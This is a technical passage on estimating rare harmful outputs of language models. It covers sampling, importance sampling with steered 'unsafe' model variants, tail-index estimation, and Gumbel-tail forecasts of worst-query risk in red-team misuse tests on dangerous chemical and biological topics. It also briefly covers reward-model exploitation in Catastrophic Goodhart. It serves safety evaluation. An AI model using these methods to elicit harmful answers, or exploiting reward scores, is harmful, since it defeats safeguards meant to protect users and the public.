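The obvious method is *repeated sampling*, which means drawing k answers to a query and dividing the number of harmful ones by k. If the true probability of a harmful answer is p, the relative standard error is about 1/√(kp). A 10% error therefore requires about 100/p answers, which is a million for p = 10⁻⁴ and 10¹¹ for p = 10⁻⁹. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 give an estimate of 0.001, with a 95% interval from about 0.0005 to 0.0018. A query with p = 10⁻⁶ will produce no harmful answers in 99% of tests of that size, and each of those tests would give it an estimate of zero and an elicitation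 score of minus infinity.

A tail fit uses only the riskiest test queries, so it can still work when less risky queries score zero. Repeated sampling is inadequate when even the riskiest test queries almost never produce a failure, which is likely for a well-trained model.

A second method avoids sampling by computing the *exact probability of a fixed target text*. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it assigns a probability to each possible next token. The probability of a whole text is the product:

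P(text | query) = P(token 1 | query) × P(token 2 | query, token 1) × …

A text of ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.1, has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, which the model can compute in a single pass. Jones and colleagues used the probability of such a handwritten text as a proxy for harmfulness because repeated sampling required too much compute. If the text shows the behavior, its probability is a lower bound on the elicitation probability, though possibly a very loose one, since a model can express the same harmful content in many other ways. If the text made up the same share of the harmful answers to every query, all probabilities would be too low by the same factor and the ranking of queries would not change, but the share may differ because some queries may favor a different wording of the same harm.

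*Importance sampling* covers all harmful answers and still gets by with fewer samples. The idea is to sample from a variant of the model that misbehaves more often, and then to correct for the difference. Let P(x) be the probability that the target model gives the answer x, U(x) the probability that the unsafe variant gives it, and h(x) the judge's verdict, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. Then

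p = Σ P(x)·h(x) = Σ U(x)·[P(x)/U(x)]·h(x)

The right-hand side is an average over answers from the variant. With k such answers x₁, …, xₖ, the estimate is therefore

(1/k) Σ [P(xᵢ)/U(xᵢ)]·h(xᵢ)

Suppose the variant gives a harmful answer 1% of the time, and each of these answers is 10,000 times less likely under the target model. A thousand samples from the variant will contain about ten harmful answers with a weight of 10⁻⁴ each, so the estimate is 10 × 10⁻⁴/1,000 = 10⁻⁶. Sampling directly from the target would take about a million answers to produce one harmful answer. The estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average, as long as the variant can produce every harmful answer that the target can.

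Being correct on average is little comfort if single estimates scatter widely. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance into two parts. Written as a relative variance, their formula is

Var/p² = (1 − u + D)/(k·u)

where u is the share of the variant's answers that are harmful. D, a chi-squared distance, measures how unevenly the variant raises the probabilities of the different harmful answers. If it raises them all by the same factor, D is zero, and with u = 0.5 a hundred samples give a 10% error however small p is.

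In practice D can be enormous. The weight of an answer is a product of one ratio per token, so a ratio of 1.1 at each of 200 tokens multiplies to nearly 200 million. The problem is even worse when the target gives some kind of harmful answer fairly often and the variant almost never does. Most runs will miss that kind of answer and return an estimate that is far too low, which is the more dangerous error for a safety estimate, while a rare run will hit it and return one that is far too high. Yang and colleagues point out that the observed weights can look stable even when unseen answers make the true variance arbitrarily large.

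Angell and colleagues built their unsafe variants by shifting the target model's internal activations so that it refuses less often. They kept each variant close to the original by blending the two models or by switching back to the original partway through an answer. The resulting estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer. About 500 samples were enough for probabilities around 10⁻⁴. Below that, the 10,000-sample estimates are unreliable, and the comparison left out queries for which they were zero. Some of the published estimates are as low as 5 × 10⁻¹², and no independent measurement confirms values that small.

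Yang and colleagues tested much rarer events by choosing ones whose true probability they could compute precisely, such as the appearance of a given token in a short text. They trained the variant separately for each event. For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ in 50-token texts from the small model GPT-2, about 1,100 samples put 95% of the estimates within a factor of ten of the truth, compared with 92 million for ordinary sampling. Including training, the saving was still about 950-fold. The saving was smaller for more complicated events, such as three given tokens appearing in any order. It was 11-fold for the rarest of these, which had a probability of about four in a million, and for four more common events it did not make up for the training. A harmful answer judged by its meaning is more complicated still. On the single-token events, the method of Dorman and colleagues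 recorded no hits below a probability of about 10⁻⁵.

Pernice and Aranguri describe another method in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026). It also needs a less safe variant but replaces the weights with an *extrapolation between models*. They mix the variant and the original in different proportions, measure how often each mixture complies with a harmful request, and plot the logarithm of this rate against the original's share. Below a compliance rate of 50%, the points lie roughly on a straight line, which they extend to the original alone. If compliance falls from 30% to 3% to 0.3% as the original's share rises from 0.5 to 0.6 to 0.7, the line predicts a rate of three in a million for the original.

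Pernice and Aranguri tried this on Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, with requests it had refused 100 times out of 100. The task was to separate the requests it would grant at least once in 100,000 attempts from those it would not. Their method sorted the requests as well as ordinary sampling did with up to 30 times as many answers. This saving applies to sorting, and an estimate can rank requests correctly while getting every probability wrong. Importance sampling did worse in the same test, but they sampled directly from the less safe variant, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues used to control the variance. The straight line is an observed pattern with no theory behind it, and Pernice and Aranguri say it may not hold in other settings.

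### When the queries are random

Importance sampling can also be applied to queries. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) made an early comparison of methods, using very small models with one to four layers. The inputs were random strings of tokens, the output was deterministic, and the event was that the model ranked a particular token as the most likely to come next. Wu and Hilton obtained the true probabilities, between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, from about four billion samples, and gave each method a budget of 65,536 model runs.

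One group of methods used importance sampling to search for inputs that made the rare token more likely. The other group used *activation extrapolation*, which fits a probability distribution to the model's internal activations or output scores on ordinary inputs, then computes how much of that distribution lies in the region where the model would output the rare token. The best version split each activation vector into two uncorrelated parts, treated them as independent, and recombined parts from different samples, which turns n samples into n² artificial ones. Importance sampling was more accurate than activation extrapolation. Both groups beat ordinary sampling, though the simplest form of activation extrapolation barely did.

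Wu and Hilton still see a use for activation extrapolation, because importance sampling has to find examples of the failure. In their example, a model computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input with a given hash is practically impossible, but the probability of that hash is easy to calculate by treating the outputs as random. The experiments covered only single tokens, so it is an open question whether this advantage carries over to harmful behavior in large models.

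In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Kim, Gu and colleagues used more realistic random queries. They varied the names and numbers in school mathematics problems to get about 100,000 versions of each, and learned from early failures which versions to sample more often. This reduced the number of model runs 156-fold for one combination of model and problem, but the other savings ranged from nothing to about 17-fold. Five-nines reliability means being right 99.999% of the time, which is a failure rate of 0.001%. The failure rates they compared in detail were far higher, such as 0.025% for one model and 0.061% for another on the same problem.

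Their more useful finding for tail estimation is that the failures were spread unevenly. In one problem, 82% of the errors by the open model gpt-oss-20b occurred when a certain fraction was 2/7. Taking a majority vote over several answers removed the accidental errors and made the concentration stronger. So a few queries have high elicitation probabilities, and most have probabilities near zero. A test sample that omitted 2/7 would have a much thinner tail than the full set of problems.

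### From measured queries to unseen ones

With an elicitation probability for each test query, a team can try to forecast the worst-query risk. Angell and colleagues did so for the 7,725 rewordings of their harmful requests. They used a random 30% of them, about 2,300, to predict the riskiest query among the other 70%, about 5,400. They put the test sample's own distribution F into the exact formula for a maximum, so the forecast probability that at least one of n unseen queries has an elicitation probability above t is

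1 − F(t)ⁿ

The forecasts were close to the outcomes at different values of t.

The forecast succeeded with very little extrapolation, because the unseen set is only 2.3 times as large as the test set and the forecast fits no tail. It gives zero probability to any value above the highest one in the test, yet in a random split of this kind, the riskiest of all 7,725 queries is among the unseen ones 70% of the time. The split also puts rewordings of the same request in both sets, so the unseen queries resemble the tested ones more closely than new requests from real users would.

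## Estimating the tail index and choosing the threshold

To forecast scores higher than any in the test, a team has to fit a tail by choosing a threshold u and estimating the tail index ξ from the k test scores above u.

### The Hill estimator

The best-known estimator of ξ, which Bruce Hill published in 1975, starts from a Pareto tail, where the share of scores above x is proportional to x^(−1/ξ). If a score X exceeds the threshold u, then log(X/u) has an exponential distribution with mean ξ. The Hill estimator is therefore the average of these logarithms:

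Hill estimate of ξ = (1/k)[log(X₁/u) + log(X₂/u) + … + log(Xₖ/u)]

Suppose the six highest scores in a test are 30, 18, 14, 12, 11 and 10. If the threshold is 10, k is 5 and the ratios of the other scores to the threshold are 3, 1.8, 1.4, 1.2 and 1.1. Their logarithms are 1.10, 0.59, 0.34, 0.18 and 0.10, and the average is 0.46.

Every ratio is above 1, so every logarithm is positive, and the estimate is positive whatever the true tail looks like. *Estimation of heavy tails in optical non-linear processes* (2020) illustrates this with log-normal data, for which the true ξ is zero. A red team whose scores have an upper bound, so that ξ may be negative, would also get a positive estimate.

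The Hill estimate also depends on where the scale's zero is. Adding 100 to all six scores leaves the true ξ unchanged but lowers the estimate from 0.46 to 0.06. This is a serious drawback for red teaming, because logits and elicitation scores are often negative. A team would have to add a constant to make them positive before taking ratios, and the choice of constant would largely determine the estimate.

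### Fitting both parameters of the GPD

Maximum likelihood has neither problem. It uses the excesses y₁, …, yₖ over the threshold and looks for the ξ and σ that give them the highest probability density under the GPD. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) writes out the function to maximize:

log-likelihood = −k log σ − (1 + 1/ξ) Σ log(1 + ξyᵢ/σ)

The maximum has no closed-form solution, so software searches for it numerically, subject to σ > 0 and 1 + ξyᵢ/σ > 0 for every excess. The second condition keeps the fitted upper endpoint, if there is one, above the highest observed score. When ξ is negative, the likelihood can grow without limit as this endpoint approaches that score, so the software must either accept a local maximum or restrict ξ.

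The *method of moments* is simpler. In an exponential distribution the standard deviation equals the mean, so the ratio of the two indicates the shape of the tail. With ȳ for the mean of the excesses and s for their standard deviation, the formula that Pérez Mendoza and Godin use to train their hedging networks is equivalent to

estimate of ξ = ½(1 − ȳ²/s²)

The estimate is zero when s equals ȳ, 0.09 when s is 10% larger than ȳ, and −0.12 when s is 10% smaller. The method requires ξ < ½ because the true variance is otherwise infinite, and the formula always returns a value below ½.

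*Probability-weighted moments* avoid squaring the excesses, so a single huge score has less influence. Let a₀ be the mean excess, and let a₁ be the mean after multiplying each excess by the share of excesses larger than it. Then

estimate of ξ = 2 − a₀/(a₀ − 2a₁)

This method works for ξ < 1. According to *Quantitative Methods in Finance*, citing a 1987 comparison by Hosking and Wallis, it is more precise than maximum likelihood in small samples when ξ is between 0 and 0.4, and the advantage fades as the sample grows.

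### How precise the estimate is

In large samples, and for ξ > −½, the maximum likelihood estimate of ξ has a standard error of about

(1 + ξ)/√k

With 100 exceedances and ξ near zero, the standard error of the estimate is 0.1. The three tail indices in the earlier return-level example, −0.1, 0 and +0.1, are therefore all within one standard error of zero, although the worst outputs they implied ranged from fairly harmless to almost maximally toxic. Halving the standard error requires four times as many exceedances. A standard error of 0.01 requires 10,000 exceedances, or 200,000 test queries if 5% of them exceed the threshold.

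The Hill estimator's standard error is ξ/√k. For ξ = 0.2 and k = 100 exceedances, this is 0.02, compared with 0.12 for maximum likelihood. The Hill estimator's error is smaller because it assumes an exact Pareto tail. A GPD has such a tail only when σ = ξu, so the Hill estimator in effect fixes the scale, while maximum likelihood estimates it from the data. If the assumption is wrong, the small standard error is misleading.

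Gösgens, van Parys and Zwart (2026), in *Large and Moderate Deviations for Conservative Tail-Index Estimation*, point out that an estimate that makes the tail too light can understate rare-event probabilities by orders of magnitude, while one that makes it too heavy only leads to excessive caution. For example, if a Pareto tail has ξ = 0.5, one exceedance in 10,000 is more than 100 times as high as the threshold. An estimate of ξ = 0.4 would give a share of one in 100,000.

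Gösgens and colleagues propose dividing the Hill estimate by 1 − θ, where θ is a safety margin. The unadjusted estimate is too low about half the time. Setting θ = 0.2 raises every estimate by a quarter, and the probability that it is still too low then shrinks exponentially with the number of exceedances, k. For an exact Pareto tail, this probability is below 10% at k = 100 and below 0.001% at k = 500. They prove that no estimator that uses the same k scores and does not depend on their unit of measurement can achieve the same exponential rate with less bias. The result covers only positive ξ, but the reasoning behind it applies to any safety forecast.

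### Bias and variance in the threshold

Normally distributed scores show how a low threshold biases the estimate and a high one makes it imprecise. Their ξ is zero in the limit but effectively negative at any finite threshold. Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, give a formula for this finite-threshold value, from which the following figures for a test of 10,000 queries come:

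| Threshold | Exceedances | ξ at the threshold | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5% | 500 | −0.20 | 0.04 |
| Top 1% | 100 | −0.13 | 0.09 |
| Top 0.1% | 10 | −0.08 | 0.29 |

At the top 5%, the estimate is precise and clearly negative, so it implies an upper limit, which normally distributed scores do not have. At the top 0.1%, the bias is small, but the estimate is too imprecise to be of much use. Testing more queries while keeping the threshold at the top 5% would only narrow the interval around the wrong value. Belzile and Davison therefore advise using a smaller share of the scores as the sample grows, but never fewer than about 20 exceedances.

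A review of more than 40 procedures for choosing the threshold found none that was best for all distributions. In most data the ordinary scores merge gradually into the tail, so there is no correct threshold. *Extreme value analysis of actuarial risks* (2011) adds that the right compromise between bias and variance depends on the purpose. An insurer may reject bias in a premium but accept it in a risk measure if that makes the estimate less variable.

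Belzile and Davison tried most of the procedures on summer rainfall in Padova from 1878 to 2016, with 3,311 daily totals above 2 mm. The procedures based on the GPD gave thresholds from 14 to 53 mm. The resulting estimates of ξ ranged from 0.07 to 0.24, but the 100-year return levels stayed between 108 and 125 mm. The procedures built mostly on the Hill estimator gave values of ξ from 0.20 to 0.51 and 100-year return levels from 48 to 348 mm. The 48 mm return level is plainly wrong, since at least 41 days in the record were wetter.

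The stability of the GPD results is encouraging, but a 100-year level lies within the range of a 139-year record. Within that range, a larger σ can offset a lower ξ, so different fits can give similar estimates. Those estimates could diverge when extrapolated to a deployment a thousand times as large as the test.

### Reading the plots

Analysts usually compare many thresholds on a plot before they settle on one.

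A *mean-excess plot* shows, for each level v, the average amount by which the scores above v exceed it. Under a GPD, this average is a straight line in v with slope ξ/(1 − ξ). A rising line indicates a heavy tail, a flat line indicates an exponential tail, and a falling line indicates a tail with an upper limit. The analyst looks for the level above which the points lie roughly on a straight line. A slope of b gives ξ = b/(1 + b), so a slope of 0.25 means ξ = 0.2.

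On a mean excess plot, ξ = −0.1 and ξ = +0.1 give slopes of −0.09 and +0.11, which are hard to tell apart by eye, especially because each point at the right-hand end averages only a few scores. The plot also fails for very heavy tails. Ghosh and Resnick prove in *A Discussion on Mean Excess Plots* (2009) that for ξ > 1, where the true mean is infinite, the suitably rescaled plot approaches a random curve as the sample grows.

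To make a *stability plot*, the analyst fits a GPD above each of a series of thresholds and plots the estimates of ξ with their intervals. If the GPD holds above some level, the estimates at all higher thresholds should differ only by sampling error. Analysts usually choose the lowest threshold from which the estimates stay level. Neighboring estimates share most of their data, so a smooth curve is weak evidence that the GPD holds. Wide intervals can also make almost any threshold look acceptable. In the Padova data, the estimates rise until about 40 mm, but the intervals are so wide that the plot does not rule out a threshold of 14 mm. Belzile and Davison recommend separately checking how well the fitted GPD matches the highest observations.

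A *Hill plot* shows the Hill estimate of ξ against k, the number of top scores used. The estimate varies widely at small k and is biased at large k, so the analyst looks for a plateau in between and reads ξ from its height. Plotting against log k widens the part of the plot where only the highest scores are used. Even so, Belzile and Davison call choosing k notoriously difficult, because the curve resembles a random walk and can show plateaus by chance.

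In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) used Hill plots in an early measurement of tails in language-model scores. They studied reward models, which steer a model's training by scoring its answers, an imperfect measure of their real quality. They prove that if the errors in the score are heavy-tailed, a model can receive an arbitrarily high score without being any more useful than before training, even under the usual penalty for diverging from the original model. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, the penalty prevents this.

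On 30,000 strings of random tokens, the Hill estimate for the reward model Starling 7B was about 0.20 at the higher values and fluctuated at the lower ones. On 16,000 texts by a chat model, the estimate never stabilized. Kwa and colleagues concluded from these and other plots that the rewards were probably light-tailed. The Hill plots alone are weak support for this, because a true plateau at 0.20 would mean a heavy tail, and because the estimate depends on where zero is set, which is typically arbitrary for reward scores. The chat model's texts provide stronger evidence, since their scores closely followed a normal distribution.

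### A preregistered test on four models

Zhou designed a stricter test for the toxicity scores that supplied the range of ξ in the earlier return-level example. The models were Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and the 12-billion-parameter Mistral-Nemo. Each completed 30,000 prompts from a public collection, and a classifier called Detoxify gave each completion a toxicity score between 0 and 1. The aim was to find out whether two models that look the same on ordinary measures can differ in ξ. Before the full runs, Zhou fixed five checks that any such pair would have to pass:

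| Check | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Same average severity | The 95% interval for the difference lies within ±0.10 |
| Same average in the worst tenth | The 95% interval for the difference lies within ±0.20 |
| Enough data | At least 500 exceedances for each model |
| Good fit | A goodness-of-fit test does not reject the GPD at the 5% level |
| Stability | Moving the threshold by two percentage points changes ξ by less than 0.05 |

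The tolerances for the averages are on the logit scale. A pair counts as different in tail shape if it passes all five checks, the 95% intervals for ξ do not overlap, and the estimates differ by more than 0.10. No pair met all of these conditions. Three results would have looked like discoveries without the checks.

A pilot run used only 2,000 prompts per condition, with the top 5%, or 100 scores, as the tail. When Zhou added random noise to Qwen's internal representation of the prompts, the estimate of ξ rose from 0.69 to 0.97. This difference of 0.28 is barely more than its standard error, which is about 0.26 by the formula. With 30,000 prompts, the estimates were 0.907 and 0.916, a difference of 0.009. The goodness-of-fit test did not reject the pilot fits, because many different GPDs fit 100 scores well.

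A separate problem with the pilot's large estimates of ξ is that a score that cannot exceed 1 cannot have a positive limiting ξ. On the original scale from 0 to 1, the full runs gave estimates between 0.91 and 1.21 for the four models, which would mean extremely heavy tails. The fit test rejected the GPD for three of the four models. When Zhou raised the threshold to the top 1%, the estimate for Mistral-Nemo fell from 1.21 to −1.01. At the lower threshold, most exceedances are small and a few are many times larger, as in a heavy tail. At the higher threshold, 14% of the exceedances are above 0.9, and this cluster near the maximum score resembles a distribution that ends abruptly.

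After a logit transform, all four estimates at the top 1% were slightly negative, and the GPD passed the fit test for every model. It is safer to read these near-zero values as the shape on the logit scale than as the true tail shape, as Zhou does. For small scores the logit is almost the same as the logarithm, which turns a Pareto tail into an exponential one, whose shape is zero. The heavy tail described scores well below 1 fairly well and failed only when extrapolated. The transform is useful because the fitted curve then stays within the limit of 1 and agrees with the data up to it.

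The last apparent discovery came from the choice of threshold. On the logit scale, Zhou compared all six pairs of models at five thresholds, from the top 5% to the top 1%. At the top 3% only, Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B passed the first four checks and their estimates differed by 0.139, with intervals that did not overlap. If Zhou had reported only this threshold, the difference would have looked like a positive result. The comparison failed the stability check because Qwen's estimate changed by more than 0.05 at the neighboring thresholds.

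However, that check is strict. The top 3% of 30,000 scores gives 900 exceedances, and the top 1% gives 300. Even if the tail is exactly a GPD, the standard error of the change in ξ between these two thresholds is almost 0.05. A pair of models would fail about half the time by chance. Zhou acknowledges that the tolerance has no theoretical basis.

To plan such a comparison, Zhou gives a formula for the number of exceedances that each model needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the 5% significance level, it is

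k ≥ 2(1.96 + 0.84)²(1 + ξ)²/Δ²

which is about 15.7/Δ² when ξ is near zero.

| Difference in ξ to detect | Exceedances per model | Prompts per model, with the top 5% as the tail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 125,600 |
| 0.07 | 3,204 | 64,080 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 31,400 |
| 0.20 | 393 | 7,860 |

These numbers are minimums. In Zhou's simulations with known tails, the full rule (separate intervals and an estimated difference above 0.10) detected a true difference of 0.15 in 90% of trials with 1,500 exceedances. It detected a true difference of 0.10 only about 46% of the time, because about half of the estimates fall below the required 0.10.

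The negative result rests on little data. Zhou used one set of prompts, and only one pair of models, Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B, was similar enough in both averages to be admissible. At the top 1%, the threshold Zhou finally reported, the two differed by 0.095, just short of the required 0.10, and their intervals overlapped. Zhou chose this threshold after seeing the results, and it leaves about 300 exceedances per model, fewer than the protocol's minimum of 500. Zhou concludes only that the test detected no difference of 0.10 or more in the one pair available, and the study does not show that the two tails have the same shape.

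Zhou also rated the same completions with a second score, which has no upper limit and measures how improbable their words were according to Qwen2.5-3B, one of the four models. The fit test rejected the GPD for every model at the top 5%, 3% and 1%, but this failure was of a different kind. The highest scores went to code fragments, website boilerplate and stray end markers, which have little in common with unusual but ordinary text. No transform can repair such a mixture, so a team would need a score that measures one kind of behavior, or a separate tail for each kind.

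### The average of the worst tenth

Many comparisons between models do not need ξ at all. The *tail value at risk* (TVaR), also known as the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), is the average score in a chosen worst share of cases. For the worst tenth of 1,000 scored outputs, a team sorts the scores and averages the highest 100. For a continuous score S whose 90% quantile is q, the definition is

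TVaR at 90% = average of S, given that S ≥ q

This measures how bad the tail is on average, and it requires no threshold model and no assumption about the tail's shape.

A bounded score can also make a simple tail average uninformative. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) measures social harm mainly by the average over each model's worst 5% of answers. Three judge models scored the answers of eleven language models to 901 sensitive prompts, so each tail average rests on about 45 answers. On a harm scale from 0 to 1, ten of the eleven models had tail averages between 0.96 and 1.00, which hardly separates them. *SHARP* therefore also uses −log(1 − harm), which has practically no upper limit. On that scale, the same ten models ranged from 3.5 to 8.4.

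They argue that averages over all prompts hide differences in the tail. Their results support this only weakly. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had nearly equal overall averages, 0.46 and 0.45, and tail averages of 3.50 and 3.78. These are the only two models that change order when ranked by tail average instead of overall average.

When the test covers the relevant share of cases well, a tail average is the better choice because it avoids the large standard error of ξ. For example, it can show whether a new version of a model is worse than the old one in its worst 5% of answers. It is not enough for estimating the worst case in a much larger deployment. Suppose two models have the same threshold u, which a tenth of each model's outputs exceed. One has an exponential tail with σ = 1, and the other has a GPD tail with ξ = 0.2 and σ = 0.8. The mean excess, σ/(1 − ξ), is 1 for both, so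 their worst tenths have the same average, u + 1. But the return level for a million queries is u + 11.5 for the first model and u + 36 for the second.

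## Forecasting the riskiest deployment query with a Gumbel tail

With ten scores above the threshold, the standard error of ξ is about 0.3, too large for a useful forecast. The method of Jones and colleagues uses only the ten highest scores, and it assumes that ξ is zero instead of estimating it. If the elicitation scores have an exponential tail, only the slope and intercept of a straight line need to be estimated. The maxima of such scores have a Gumbel limit, which gives the Gumbel-tail method its name.

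### The procedure

From here on, ψ stands for the elicitation score and S(ψ) for its survival function.

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each of the m test queries and compute ψ = −log(−log p).
2. Sort the scores and assign the i-th highest a survival of i/(m + 1).
3. Fit a straight line, log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b, to the ten highest scores by least squares. The slope a is negative.
4. Find the score that one query in n exceeds. Its survival is 1/n, so aψ + b = −log n, and the score is Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a.
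5. Turn this score back into a probability, exp(−exp(−Q(n))). This is the forecast of the worst-query risk.

The formula that Jones and colleagues print for step 4 has the wrong sign before b. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) give the correct version in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. It is the return level of an exponential tail, u + σ log(nζ), with σ = −1/a.

Only the ten highest scores matter, so a team can stop sampling answers to queries that clearly score lower. Jones and colleagues suggest this and also propose importance sampling, which Angell and colleagues later implemented.

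The values i/(m + 1) in step 2 are *plotting positions*, estimates of how rare each observed score is. On average, a share i/(m + 1) of the whole distribution lies above the i-th highest of m draws. The share of test scores above each score would not work as an estimate, because it is zero for the highest score and zero has no logarithm. Jones and colleagues do not say which positions they used. Schwarzer and Niekum inferred the positions from a published plot, and calculate that i/m would give almost the same forecast.

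Statisticians have argued about plotting positions for almost a century. *Plotting positions in extreme value analysis* (2006) argues that i/(m + 1) is the only correct choice for estimating return periods. Mackay and Jonathan (2021), in *Sampling Properties and Empirical Estimates of Extreme Events*, prefer the median to the mean, which makes the return period of the highest observation 44% longer. This choice matters less than sampling variation. By Mackay and Jonathan's formula, the highest of 1,000 scores falls between the one-in-330 score and the one-in-19,500 score in 90% of cases. Fitting the line to ten scores averages out some of this variation.

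The forecast also depends on the direction of the regression. Jones and colleagues regress the log survival on the score. Schwarzer and Niekum show that regressing the score on the log survival gives a lower forecast at any n beyond the test size, unless the ten points lie exactly on a line.

### A forecast from two points

Suppose a team tests 1,000 queries. The highest elicitation probability is 0.01 and the tenth highest is 0.0001. We draw the line through only these two points to keep the arithmetic simple.

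| | Highest | Tenth highest |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability p | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| −log p | 4.61 | 9.21 |
| Elicitation score ψ | −1.53 | −2.22 |
| Survival | 1/1,001 | 10/1,001 |

Between the two points, the survival falls tenfold and −log p halves. The fitted line continues this pattern, so each tenfold increase in the number of queries halves −log p again. A deployment of 100,000 queries is two tenfold increases beyond the test, so the forecast for −log p is 4.61/4 = 1.15. The forecast worst-query risk is e^(−1.15), or about 0.32.

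The formula gives the same answer. The slope is a = −log 10/log 2 = −3.32 and the intercept is b = −11.98, so

Q(100,000) = −(11.51 − 11.98)/(−3.32) = −0.14

which corresponds to a probability of 0.32.

Halving −log p means taking the square root of p, so the forecast rises with each tenfold increase in queries, from 0.01 at a thousand to 0.1 at ten thousand, 0.32 at a hundred thousand and 0.56 at a million. The worst query in the test fails once in a hundred attempts, but the worst in a deployment of a million queries should fail more than half the time.

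The forecast depends heavily on the top score. If the highest probability in the test had been 0.003 instead of 0.01, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 0.10, and at 0.03 it would be 0.60. A fit to ten points is more stable than a line through two, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts also vary with the test set.

### What the straight line implies about p

Write the slope a as −c. Taking exponentials on both sides of the fitted line gives S(ψ) ≈ e^b · e^(−cψ). Since e^(−ψ) = −log p, the share of queries with an elicitation probability above p is about

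e^b · (−log p)^c

Close to p = 1, −log p is nearly the same as 1 − p, so this share is about

e^b · (1 − p)^c

Each halving of the distance to 1 therefore divides the share of queries by 2^c. *Tail Properties of Multivariate Archimedean Copulas* (2010) gives this kind of power law at a finite upper endpoint as the condition for a Weibull limit. So if ψ has an exponential tail, the elicitation probabilities have a Weibull-type tail, with an upper endpoint of exactly 1 and a tail index of ξ = −1/c. In the example, c is 3.32 and ξ is −0.30. Conversely, if the share of queries above p shrinks like (1 − p)^c near 1, then ψ has an exponential tail with slope −c.

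The method assumes that some queries come arbitrarily close to certain failure, and that a large enough deployment will contain them. Whatever the test results, the forecast cannot level off at a value such as 0.2. In the example, it passes 0.5 at about 540,000 queries and 0.99 at about 700 billion.

The assumption can be false. For example, if a developer adds a filter that blocks 19 out of 20 harmful answers at random, whatever the query, then no query can have an elicitation probability above 0.05 for the whole system. The ten highest test scores might still lie close to a straight line, and the method would then err on the side of caution by forecasting probabilities that the system cannot reach.

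The endpoint also depends on the source of the queries. If users can ask the model to repeat harmful text, some queries may well elicit it with probability near 1. A source that excludes such requests may have a lower endpoint, even for the same model.

### Why a Gumbel tail?

Jones and colleagues motivate the Gumbel type with an analogy to pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. During pretraining, the model's average log-loss, the mean of −log p over the words it should have predicted, falls roughly as a power of the amount of computation. For a fixed harmful text, −log p is also a log-loss. Picking the riskiest of n queries resembles optimization, with more queries in place of more training. This suggests that

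highest ψ among n queries ≈ A log n + B

for some constants A and B. If so, the share of queries above ψ is roughly e^(−(ψ − B)/A), which is an exponential tail.

This argument adds little, because assuming that the highest score grows in proportion to log n is equivalent to assuming that the tail is exponential. The argument therefore depends entirely on how well the analogy with training holds. In training, each step builds on the one before, whereas the sampled queries are independent. Pretraining losses also approach a floor above zero, because no model can predict text perfectly. If −log p had a similar floor, the elicitation probabilities would have an upper limit below 1. With a floor of 0.7, for example, no query could have an elicitation probability above 0.5, and the straight line would eventually be too high.

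Jones and colleagues also appeal to the limit theorem. The logarithm of a Gumbel distribution's survival function is nearly a straight line at high values, and they argue that the same holds for any scores whose maxima have a Gumbel limit, but the limit guarantees this only locally. The condition for a Gumbel limit allows the slope of the log survival function to change slowly with the level, and a slow change adds up over several orders of magnitude. *Estimation of the finite right endpoint in the Gumbel domain* (2013) assigns the normal, exponential and log-normal distributions to the Gumbel type, but only the exponential has a straight log survival function.

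To see how much this matters, take the two points of the example and suppose that the elicitation scores follow a normal distribution that passes through both:

| Queries n | Forecast from a straight line | Forecast from a normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 100,000 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| 1 million | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| 1 billion | 0.93 | 0.72 |

Both columns agree with the test data at the two points, and both belong to the Gumbel type, so extreme value theory alone gives no reason to prefer the first. We can only justify the straight line by how well it forecasts.

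### Forecasts of misuse

For their main experiment, Jones and colleagues chose 19 topics involving dangerous chemicals and biological agents, and wrote a short harmful answer for each. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to be helpful without refusing then generated 100,000 queries per topic, following the approach of Perez and colleagues. The team removed queries that contained the answer's key term, because a real attacker would not know it. The targets were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the smaller Claude 3 Haiku, and the base models of both, which had not been trained as assistants. In most tests, the elicitation probability was the exact probability of the prepared answer.

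The team divided each topic's queries into separate test sets of m queries and deployment sets of n queries, with m between 100 and 1,000 and n between 10,000 and 90,000. They forecast the highest elicitation probability in each deployment set and compared it with the actual one. When n is 90,000, a single pair of sets uses most of a topic's queries, so each value of m has at most 76 forecasts across the 19 topics and four models.

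The baseline fits a normal distribution to all m elicitation scores, using their mean and standard deviation, and calculates its expected maximum. It is called the log-normal method because −log p is log-normal when the scores are normal. Normal scores also have a Gumbel limit, so the comparison tests whether the ten highest scores predict the extremes better than the whole sample does, not whether one extreme value type predicts them better than another.

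The table gives the average absolute error of the forecasts in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast is off by a factor of ten. The last two rows come from an experiment on misaligned answers, described below.

| Forecast | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse: behavior frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Misuse: aggregate risk, m = 1,000 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
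| Misaligned answers: worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned answers: behavior frequency | 1.0 | 4.1 |

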